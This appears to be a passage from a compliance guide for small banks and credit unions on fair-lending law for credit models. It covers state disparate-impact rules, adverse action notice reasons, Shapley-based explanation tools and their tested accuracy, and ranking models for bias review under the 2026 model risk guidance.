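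The office also objected to a rule that, until 2023, automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. It alleged that Earnest had trained a model on its underwriters' past discretionary decisions, which can carry any bias in those decisions into the model. It also alleged that Earnest had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.

Earnest must now maintain written policies for its models, test the models for fair lending problems, keep records of the results and report to the Attorney General. These terms bind only Earnest, and because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether the law required this testing. The settlement is still the most concrete sign other lenders have of what a state enforcer looks for. The main allegation concerned an input that many developers would have considered ordinary.

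### Illinois, Colorado, California and New York

Illinois enacted the Civil Rights Safeguard Act on July 31, 2026. From January 1, 2027, financial institutions may not use loan or credit card criteria that have a discriminatory effect unless the criteria are necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest that no other practice could serve, according to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026). State human rights investigators can look into a lender while its usual regulator is examining it, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026) explains.

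Colorado has moved away from mandatory testing. Its 2024 AI law would have required lenders to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. Banks and credit unions would have counted as compliant if their regulators already imposed equivalent requirements, including regular audits for discrimination, and many firms with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from the assessments. The legislature postponed the law to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on notices, explanations and human review, and the old exemptions may not carry over.

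California's fair housing law recognizes disparate impact in mortgage lending. For other consumer credit, the state's main civil rights statute, the Unruh Act, generally requires proof of intent. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California among the states that uphold disparate impact in lending, but that description fits mortgages better than car loans.

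Governor Gavin Newsom also signed the California Fair Lending Examination Act around the end of September 2026 (McNamara, 2026, *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust*). The bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, said it would require regular examinations of covered mortgage lenders for compliance with nondiscrimination laws, according to the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027, matter less to most consumer lenders because they exempt data covered by the federal financial privacy law, including most of the data in a loan application.

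New York's Human Rights Law bans discrimination in credit. It permits decisions based on "factually supportable, objective differences" in creditworthiness but bars creditors from relying on aggregate statistics about race and other protected characteristics. A December 2025 amendment added disparate impact to the law, but only for employment. An applicant for a car loan therefore has a less certain disparate impact claim in New York than in New Jersey.

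### When federal law displaces state law

National banks do not have to follow a state consumer finance law that "prevents or significantly interferes with" their federal powers. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), and Congress put it into Dodd-Frank. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Court told judges to apply it by comparing the state law with those in its earlier cases. A general ban on discrimination will probably still apply to national banks. A law dictating which factors a bank may use in a credit score would be easier to challenge.

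A national bank also has some protection from state investigators. After New York's attorney general asked national banks for lending data, the Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) that states may not inspect a national bank's records on their own authority. They may still sue the bank under a state law that federal law does not displace.

An NCUA rule overrides state limits on federal credit unions' interest rates and repayment terms, but the agency wrote that it did not intend to override state laws on credit discrimination. Whether those state laws apply depends on ECOA, which preserves state laws that give applicants more protection than it does. That provision also makes the MBA's preemption claim harder to win. Only NCUA may examine federal credit unions. State-chartered credit unions have neither the override of state rate and repayment limits nor exclusive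 federal examination.

Federal efforts to override state AI laws have had limited results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 the department joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law, and the legislature replaced the law the next month. The suit may have hastened the replacement, but Colorado's governor and businesses had wanted changes since 2024. These federal efforts target AI laws, so they are less of a threat to a general civil rights statute such as New Jersey's.

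### Private suits and their time limits

| Claim | Where to bring it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | Court | Five years from the violation |
| FHA | Court | Two years from when the practice occurred or ended |
| FHA | Complaint to HUD | One year from when the practice occurred or ended |
| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | State court | Two years |
| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | Complaint to the Division on Civil Rights | 180 days |

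If a federal agency or the Justice Department starts a case within ECOA's five-year limit for suing, victims can sue within a year of that date, even if the five years have run out. Under the FHA, time spent on a HUD complaint does not count toward the two-year limit for suing, and continued use of a discriminatory model can keep that period open.

Successful plaintiffs can recover their losses and attorney's fees under both statutes. The FHA doesn't cap punitive damages, but ECOA limits them to $10,000 for an individual. In a class action, the ECOA limit is $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A credit union with a net worth of $6 million would therefore pay a class no more than $60,000 in punitive damages under ECOA, though it could owe far more in actual losses and legal fees.

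Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for only 25 months. A lender that deletes them at that point might have to defend its model without the data in the fourth year.

### How unfair-practices law could reach a model

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Massachusetts relied on its own in the Earnest case. These laws matter most where disparate-impact claims are uncertain. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, compare the two approaches, using the federal definition of unfairness. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

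1. **It causes substantial injury.** A wrongly denied or overpriced loan could qualify.
2. **Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.** Applicants cannot change their race and usually cannot see how a model scored them.
3. **Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.** A lender would probably point to more accurate decisions or cheaper credit.

The third condition replaces the search for a less discriminatory alternative with a weighing of harms and benefits. The result depends heavily on which benefits a court counts. Almost any model would pass if the court counts everything the lender gains from automation, but if it counts only the gain over a fairer model, a tiny improvement in accuracy might not justify a much wider gap between groups.

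Gillis and colleagues trained between 250 and 464 models on each of three public datasets and compared their accuracy with their gaps in approval rates. For the German credit data, they assumed that a 10-point gap between men and women would trigger disparate-impact review and a 15-point gap would count as substantial injury. Under those assumptions, the most accurate model would face a disparate-impact claim but not an unfairness claim. They chose the thresholds for illustration and note that the result could reverse if a small gap seriously hurt a few people. Lenders therefore cannot use the simulation to determine which law is stricter.

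Federal agencies have tried treating discrimination as an unfair practice, with mixed results. The FTC brought its first such case in 2022, against the car dealer Passport. The CFPB added discrimination to its examination manual on unfair practices the same year, but a federal court threw out the change in 2023 and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

State laws vary widely. Gillis and colleagues report that seven states exempt most lenders. New York, by contrast, expanded its attorney general's power in February 2026 to cover unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones.

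### A procedure for a credit union that lends in two states

Suppose a credit union with a New Jersey charter also lends to members in New York. It can work out its exposure as follows:

1. **Sort the loans** by product and by state, using the property's location for mortgages and the member's home for everything else.
2. **Start with housing loans.** The FHA allows disparate-impact claims in both states. In New Jersey, the credit union must also be ready to prove that it had no less discriminatory alternative.
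3. **Check each state's civil rights law for other loans.** New Jersey's covers the effects of a car loan model. New York's position is uncertain enough to ask a lawyer.
4. **Check each state's unfair-practices law**, including any exemption for lenders and whether borrowers can sue or only the attorney general can.
5. **Apply the stricter answer to any model used in both states.** If New Jersey law gives the credit union a reason to test its car loan model, the same test can include its New York applicants.
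6. **Record the date and check again** when a law takes effect or a court rules on the MBA's suit.

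## Give applicants the real reasons for a denial

Lenders in every state must still explain denials after the federal changes of 2025 and 2026. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the April 2026 rule removed the effects test but did not change this duty. A lender therefore has to know why its model turned down each applicant, even if it never compares results between groups.

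Congress added the requirement to ECOA in 1976 because it expected that lenders who had to state their reasons would be less likely to discriminate. It also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so they could improve their finances or correct a mistake in their records.

### What the notice has to contain

If the adverse action notice leaves out the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. Regulation B requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons for the denial. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that her score was too low.

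The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of the rule, contains most of the detail. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd. If the age of the car lowered the applicant's score the most, the notice must list it. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the application, so "length of residence" is acceptable without adding that the applicant moved too recently. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

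The reasons also have to come from the stage that the applicant failed. The credit union in the car loan example sends scores between 600 and 680 to a loan officer. An applicant who scores 580 should receive reasons from the score. If a loan officer refuses someone who scores 640, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. If an applicant scores 720 but fails a fixed limit on debt payments, the notice has to cite her debts relative to her income.

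Regulation B includes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A lender that uses a sample notice properly satisfies the rule. But the list reflects traditional underwriting, so a lender whose model scores other factors has to write its own reasons for them.

For consumer loans, the score disclosure under the Fair Credit Reporting Act must also include up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, but the score may not be the reason for the denial. The applicant with the 720 score might read that her credit history is short, although the credit union denied her because of her debts. So under the commentary, listing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA, and neither does telling her that the lender used a credit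 report. If late payments in the report led to the denial, the notice must name them.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender still owes specific reasons when its algorithm prevents it from identifying them accurately. If a model is too complex for the lender to explain a denial, using it may violate ECOA, according to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). A footnote in the circular adds that lenders must validate any method that only approximates how the model reached a decision.

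Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders may not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons are inaccurate or too vague. For instance, if a model rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, according to the law firm BH Law PLLC.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day without criticizing the content of any of them. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), which advocates for borrowers, argues that the circulars' reasoning is as persuasive as before because the statute, the rule and the commentary have not changed. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from the trade group America's Credit Unions, advises members to be careful about changing their procedures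 because states and individuals can still sue.

Most of what the CFPB wrote follows from rules that still bind lenders:

| Point in the circulars | Basis since the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| A complex model does not excuse a lender from giving reasons | ECOA and Regulation B, which have no exception for complex models |
| A lender may not tick the nearest reason on the checklist if it is inaccurate | The commentary's requirement to describe the factors actually scored |
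| A lender must disclose a factor even if the applicant would not expect it | The commentary's "age of automobile" example |
| A lender must validate methods that approximate the model | No explicit requirement, though a lender can hardly know its reasons are accurate without checking |
| Broad labels may hide the real reason | The word "specific" in Regulation B, without the CFPB's examples of how much detail is enough |

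### Picking reasons from a scorecard

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a denial based on a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

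For example, a lender might use a scorecard with four factors and a passing score of 130, and turn down an applicant who scores 95. Three of the factors are inquiries (her recent applications for credit), utilization (the share of her credit limits she is using), and file age (the length of her credit history).

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
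|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 25 | 40 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| Utilization | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Payment history | 35 | 43 | 8 | 50 | 15 |
| File age | 15 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 133 | 38 | 165 | 70 |

Her main problem is inquiries when she is compared with applicants just above the cutoff, but utilization when she is compared with all applicants, in which case inquiries rank last. A notice with two reasons would list inquiries and utilization under the first method, but utilization and file age under the second. Her file and score are the same in both cases, and the CFPB accepts both methods.

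The comparison with applicants just above the cutoff seems better suited to a denial notice. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a notice should explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, which calls for comparing the applicant with people who barely passed. This applicant needs 35 more points to pass, and matching that group's average on all four factors in the comparison would give her 38. The other comparison partly measures her against people who passed easily.

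Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to either of these. The commentary doesn't define the phrase, so a lender that measured, for example, how far an applicant's score on each factor fell below the maximum would have to judge for itself whether the results were close enough.

### Shapley values for machine-learning models

A machine-learning model has no table of points to compare, so lenders need another way to find the reasons for a denial. The most common is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Lenders use it to divide the difference between two credit scores among the factors in the applicant's file.

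Researchers at Wells Fargo adapted a version called baseline Shapley to denial notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). It works as follows:

1. **Choose a reference**, such as an approved applicant or a typical approved profile.
2. **Score the reference** with the model.
3. **Switch the factors one at a time** from the reference's values to the denied applicant's, and record how much the predicted risk changes at each switch.
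4. **Repeat this for every possible order** of switching, because a factor's effect can depend on which others have already changed.
5. **Average each factor's changes.** The averages add up exactly to the gap between the two scores, and the factors that raised the risk most become the candidate reasons.

In symbols, the value for factor j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

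Here n is the number of factors, and S stands for each possible set of factors other than j. The term f(S) is the predicted risk when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before j.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors, measured in log-odds of default. A past delinquency adds 3 to the applicant's risk and her inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilization together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. The factors can be switched in 24 possible orders. Utilization adds the full 4 in the half where it switches after credit history and nothing in the rest, so it gets an average of 2, as does credit history. The four values (3, 2.5, 2 and 2) add up to the total gap of 9.5.

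A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But if the applicant lowered only her credit utilization, her risk would fall by 4, more than it would from fixing either listed problem. If the credit bureau had reported her utilization wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this problem, but it could miss real reasons for a denial. Suppose a model applies the same penalty whether an applicant has a recent bankruptcy, a recent foreclosure, or both. If she has both, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason.

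Calculating exact Shapley values for six factors requires 64 runs of the model for each reference, and 20 factors would require more than a million. Most lenders instead use software that estimates the values, usually a package called SHAP. Another common tool, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's scores for slightly altered versions of the applicant's data.

### Inputs that overlap

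Machine-learning models often contain several inputs that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a model has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and each adds 1.0 to the applicant's risk, while credit utilization adds 1.5. Utilization comes first if the lender ranks each input separately, but late payments come first, with 3.0, if the lender treats them as one factor. The second ranking is probably closer to what a loan officer would say about the file.

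Some inputs also cannot change independently. Utilization is a card balance divided by its limit, so switching only the balance would create a record that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, therefore switch balance, limit and utilization together. They warn that adding up the inputs' separate values does not generally give the right total for the group, so the software has to treat the inputs as a group from the start.

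Grouping loses some detail. If the model penalizes an applicant's revolving credit as a whole, the lender still has to find out whether the specific reason is "high utilization", "high balance" or "low credit limit".

### The reference group matters more than the model's errors

Sudjianto and Burakov also tested how much the reasons depend on the choice of reference. They simulated credit bureau records, trained a gradient-boosted model and declined the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. They then explained each denial twice, each time using 50 applicants who had narrowly passed as the reference. They drew the first 50 at random and chose the second 50 for their similarity to the declined applicant, as measured by the model.

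The top reason changed for 32 percent of declined applicants, compared with about 7 percent when the trained model was replaced with the true risk formula. So a lender with an accurate model and a sound method could still give many applicants a different top reason depending on a setting few people would think to ask about.

In one case, the applicant had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly chosen group also used 53 percent on average, but only about half had ever been late, so delinquency was by far the main reason in that comparison. Everyone in the similar group had been late but used only 27 percent of their limits, so compared with that group, her main problem was revolving credit. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the shift was unusually large, and the 32 percent figure comes from simulated data, so a real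 lender's results could differ.

Both groups consist of applicants who narrowly passed, so the commentary doesn't clearly favor either. The random group is closer to the commentary's wording, which refers to applicants near the passing score in general. Comparison with the similar group may lead to more useful advice for someone who can't erase a late payment but can pay down a credit card. A lender should use the same kind of reference group for every applicant and record why it chose that kind.

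### How explanation tools performed in tests

The largest independent test of these tools comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, and two Stanford professors. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, used a national sample of credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train models ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers took 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10 percent and treated them as rejected. Five technology companies and four open-source tools then each selected four inputs as most responsible for each rejection.

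To check the answers, the researchers looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs really explained the rejection, the model should have rejected these "neighbors" too. In the complex models, the results depended heavily on the type of tool:

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Neighbors the model accepted | Applicants approved after the four inputs changed |
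|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the risk most | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance. Two other tools used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, and the worse of these had 24 percent of neighbors accepted. Ranking by size alone can list an input that helped the applicant as a reason for rejecting her. A lender can simply ask its vendor how its tool ranks inputs.

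The differences were smaller for the logistic regression, which accepted 9 percent of neighbors with the better SHAP tools and 18 percent with LIME. A poor choice of tool therefore matters less for a lender that uses a simple model.

Even the better tools often gave different results. On the complex models, two of them typically shared only 1.8 of their four inputs, or about 2.3 when the researchers grouped inputs of the same type. For the logistic regression, they shared 2.4. So two lenders with the same model and equally good software could send the same person quite different notices.

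The last column of the table shows that fixing the four inputs seldom led to approval. The researchers also asked the companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For one of the complex models, the most successful approach worked for 98 percent of applicants but required an average of 235 changes per applicant. The law does not require a notice to show applicants how to get approved, and for models like these a short list of reasons probably can't show them.

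The study has important gaps. The credit bureau hid the names of certain inputs, so the researchers could not test how lenders turn inputs into the phrases applicants read. Because nobody knew the true reasons for each rejection, the tests compare tools only with each other and with chance. Many of the rejected applicants were far from the cutoff. The researchers kept the companies' results anonymous, so a lender cannot look up how its own vendor did.

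*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested several language models that generate denial reasons, using real mortgage applications and changing whether the home was in a minority neighborhood. Llama models cited insufficient collateral more often for minority neighborhoods, although the loan-to-value ratios were identical. One version also cited credit history, which was not in the prompt. Telling the models to avoid bias sometimes only changed the problem. One model, for example, gave fewer specific reasons and answered "Other" more often. A lender can use a language model to reword a notice, but the reasons should come from the system that made the decision.

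### Accuracy and unusual data

Regulators have never set a minimum accuracy for the reasons lenders give for a denial. Even in the 2022 circular, they told lenders to validate their methods without saying how. Researchers have proposed many measures of accuracy, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose the notice in the bankruptcy and foreclosure example lists only the bankruptcy. That reason passes a test of whether the listed factor is enough to produce the penalty by itself. It fails a test of whether the penalty disappears without that factor, because the foreclosure remains. If a vendor advertises that its reasons are 95 percent accurate, the lender needs to know which test the vendor used.

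It is also unclear how a lender should describe unusual data. The commentary requires it to name the factor, but not to say how the factor hurt the applicant. Most people can guess how "length of residence" counted against them, but if a model uses checking account records, "account activity" could mean overdrafts, gambling or irregular paychecks. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB suggested that "purchasing history" would be too vague if particular purchases had led to a lower credit limit. Without that guidance, a lender has to decide how much detail the word "specific" requires. Naming the behavior, such as "overdrafts in the past six months", is safer.

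Even a familiar reason on a denial notice can mislead an applicant. The simulated applicant with 53 percent utilization had a credit history of more than 24 years, yet when she was compared with the randomly chosen group, that history was the second-largest factor against her. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built an odd pattern into their data, in which long histories raised the risk of people with high utilization. A notice that listed "length of credit history" would be technically correct, but she would almost certainly conclude that hers was too short. When a factor counts against applicants in a way they would not expect, the lender should explain how and should also ask whether the model has learned a real pattern.

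### How to audit 25 notices by hand

A compliance officer can check denial notices without any statistical software:

1. **Draw the sample.** Sort the last quarter's denials by whether a score, a fixed rule or a loan officer decided them. Pick 25 at random, with some from each group.
2. **Collect the records.** For each denial, get the application, the credit report, the score with its reason codes, the decision log and any notes by the loan officer.
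3. **Write down the reasons before reading the notice.** Otherwise it is easy to find support in the file for whatever the notice says. For a scorecard, calculate the shortfalls as in the example above.
4. **Compare these reasons with the notice**, using the checks in the table below.
5. **Trace each mistake to its cause.** A typing error affects one applicant, but if the software translates a reason code into the wrong phrase, every notice with that code is wrong.

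| What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The notice went out within 30 days of a completed application | The lender mailed it on day 41 |
| The reasons are specific | "Did not meet our credit standards" |
| The reasons match the decision log | The notice cites low income, but the applicant failed the debt limit |
| The reasons come from the right stage | The notice lists score factors for someone who passed the score and whom a loan officer then refused |
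| No principal reason is missing | The car's age cost the most points but does not appear |
| "Incomplete application" is true | The lender had enough information to decide and did so |
| The credit score disclosure is complete | The notice lists key factors but leaves out the score |

The officer cannot recalculate a vendor's machine-learning score, but she can ask the vendor which reference group it uses. She can then have the vendor rescore five of the applications, changing the factor behind the first listed reason to a value typical of approved applicants. The predicted risk should usually fall noticeably. If it doesn't, the vendor should be able to show why, for example because a second factor triggers the same penalty. The lender's contract may need to give it a right to this help.

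A sample of 25 notices will catch common problems but can miss rare ones. If one notice in ten is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is about 93 percent, but it falls to about 40 percent if only one in fifty is wrong. The officer should therefore repeat the audit, especially after the vendor updates the model or the lender changes its cutoffs.

Regulation B excuses a faulty notice if a clerical or technical error caused it despite reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. The lender has to correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. Dated audit records can help show that the lender had such procedures, but they would not excuse a lender that discovered its notices gave wrong reasons and kept sending them.

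## Decide how much scrutiny each model needs, built or bought

A small lender cannot check every tool equally closely, so it has to decide which ones matter most. Banks make this choice as part of model risk management, their procedures for listing, validating and monitoring the models they rely on. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued new guidance on model risk management. It places few demands on small banks and does not mention fair lending. A lender can still use the methods in it to plan a bias review if it ranks its tools by their effect on applicants as well as by the money at stake.

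### The April 2026 guidance

The OCC issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Scorecards and gradient-boosted trees fit this definition. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A flat limit on debt payments relative to income is therefore probably not a model, even if it leads to more denials than the credit score does.

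How much scrutiny a model needs depends mainly on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models used to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements are more material. The agencies also consider a model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

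Validation has three parts. Reviewers first examine the model's design and data, and might ask whether a model trained on credit card borrowers suits car loans. They then compare its predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5 percent chance of default, about 50 should have defaulted. Finally, the bank monitors whether the model keeps working as the bank's customers, products and market change. Banks usually validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start sooner if it limits how it uses the model or watches it more closely.

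The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. One example could be a $600 million bank that lends nationwide through an online partner.

The guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about both, but had not done so by July, when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

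Banks do not have to follow this guidance. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but added in a footnote that they may act on violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor model management. An examiner should not criticize a bank just for lacking a model inventory, but can cite it for violating ECOA if a neglected model causes it to send inaccurate denial notices.

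The main changes from the 2011 guidance appear below, based mostly on a comparison in Management Solutions' *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method applying statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
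| Size of bank | No threshold, though the FDIC's 2017 version generally left out banks under $1 billion | Most relevant above $30 billion |
| Who validates | Strong emphasis on reviewers' independence from developers | The rigor of the review matters more than the bank's organization chart |
| Internal audit | A specific part of the framework | Only where a bank already includes it |
| Failure to follow it | No promise about criticism | No supervisory criticism |

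The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies narrowed the definition to cover fewer systems. The agencies also dropped their explicit expectations for boards of directors, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

OCC and Federal Reserve staff were still asking banks hard questions about AI in June 2026, according to a Reuters report that Sexton (2026) describes in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*.

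### How often a community bank must validate

Six months before the new guidance, the OCC had already relaxed its approach to smaller banks in Bulletin 2025-26, *Model Risk Management* (2025). The 2011 guidance had recommended validating models at "some fixed interval", and many people took this to mean every year. Even small, simple banks were running full annual validations, or had set up modeling teams in case a vendor's product failed.

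The OCC said in a bulletin that it does not require community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets) to validate their models every year. Its examiners will not give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how thoroughly it validates its models, provided the bank "reasonably determined" both from its risks and its use of models. A bank should therefore keep a short note of its reasons. The OCC has since rescinded the 2011 guidance, but it did not withdraw the bulletin, and its *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites the bulletin approvingly.

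The bulletin applies only to national banks and federal savings associations. In another bulletin, the OCC (2025) ended its policy of assessing fair lending risk in every examination cycle at community banks, though examiners may still do so when they see a reason. A small national bank could now go through an examination without examiners asking about bias in its models.

State-chartered banks may get more questions about AI from state examiners. In September 2026, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks.

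### What the NCUA offers credit unions

The NCUA did not join the 2026 guidance or the 2011 version. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NCUA's own guidance on model risk was limited in scope and detail. It recommended that the guidance cover more of the models credit unions use. A credit union can use the banks' guidance, but no NCUA document makes it the standard for a credit score.

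The NCUA also has less power over vendors than the bank regulators do, since they can examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Congress gave the NCUA a similar power in 1998 to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, and let it expire at the end of 2001. NCUA examiners can ask a credit union what it knows about a score it bought, but they generally cannot inspect the company that built the score without its consent. They have somewhat better access to service organizations that credit unions own, which must open their books to the agency.

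In a 2007 letter, the NCUA told credit unions to assess the risk of a vendor relationship, investigate the vendor and monitor its work. Bank regulators recommend the same basic steps. A credit union has more reason to take them seriously than a bank does, because no federal examiner is likely to have looked at the vendor first.

### Fair lending is missing from the model guidance

Neither the 2026 guidance nor Bulletin 2025-26 mentions fair lending. The 2026 guidance also defines model risk more narrowly. In 2011 the agencies defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on faulty or misused models, and they now refer to "adverse financial consequences". A model that wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants can seriously harm them while costing the bank very little.

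The OCC rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models along with the 2011 guidance. The bulletin's appendix had covered compliance as well as safety and soundness, and the OCC did not replace the bulletin with anything specific to credit scores.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the administration's new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but mostly concerns the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance excludes, and it sets no expectations for banks. The advocacy group Better Markets objected that it ignores fair lending risks when algorithms deny credit, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework does have a compliance section. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use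 of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes it as saying that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but can make violations harder to detect. This applies to fair lending, but without specifying what examiners should look for.

The lack of guidance does not exempt anyone from fair-lending law. ECOA and the FHA have no $30 billion threshold, and a New Jersey bank must comply with the state's disparate-impact rule whether or not its model is "material".

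A bank can complete an ordinary validation without learning anything about bias. Suppose a model predicts a 5 percent default rate for each of two groups, 800 white borrowers and 200 Hispanic borrowers, or 50 defaults in all. If 44 of the white borrowers and 6 of the Hispanic borrowers default, the total is exactly right. But only 3 percent of the Hispanic borrowers default, so the model may have overstated their risk. The validator would see this only by comparing the groups.

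### Ranking the tools at a $600 million bank

The first step is an inventory of everything that affects who gets credit or what they pay. For each tool, the bank should record:

- the version, the vendor and the staff member responsible
- the loan products and states where the bank uses it
- its inputs, including other scores
- the decision it affects, with any cutoffs
- whether staff can override it, and how often they do
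- the dates of the last change, the last validation and the last comparison of groups

The bank should include fixed rules and grids even though the 2026 guidance does not count them as models. It should also ask its software vendor about fraud and identity checks, which may stop an application before it is scored. The ICBA offers community banks a policy template that could reduce the drafting (*Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance*, 2026).

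Next, the bank ranks each tool twice, once by the money at stake and once by its effect on applicants, and uses the higher rank to decide on scrutiny. Here is how this might look for a bank with $600 million in assets:

| Tool | Use | Money at stake | Effect on applicants | Scrutiny for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased credit score | Denies car and home improvement loans below 600; officers review scores from 600 to 680 | High: $90 million in loans | High | High |
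| Vendor underwriting model | Approves or denies online personal loans with no human review | Low: $9 million in loans | High: 900 denials a year | High |
| Pricing grid | Sets the rate by score band; officers may cut it by up to half a point | Medium | Medium: changes what borrowers pay | Medium |
| Marketing model | Picks 15,000 households to receive car loan offers | Low | Medium: affects who hears of the offer | Medium |

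The underwriting model shows why the second ranking matters. Its loans make up only 1.5 percent of the bank's assets, so a ranking by exposure alone would put it near the bottom, even though nobody at the bank reviews its denials. By contrast, the bank's model of interest rate risk would have a great deal of money at stake but no direct effect on applicants, so it would need ordinary validation but no bias review.

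The OCC uses a similar idea in its AI framework, where risk may depend on consequences and human oversight instead of technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026).

The pricing grid is probably not a model under the 2026 guidance, although a bank that derived it from estimates of default might disagree. Either way, the officers' discounts need the most attention. If officers give them mostly to men among borrowers with the same scores, the bank may have a disparate treatment problem.

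The marketing model is harder to judge because people who never receive an offer do not show up in the bank's approval rates, so the bank has to compare the households it selected with those it passed over. If it starts using the model to sell home equity loans, it should raise the scrutiny level to high, because the Fair Housing Act would then apply.

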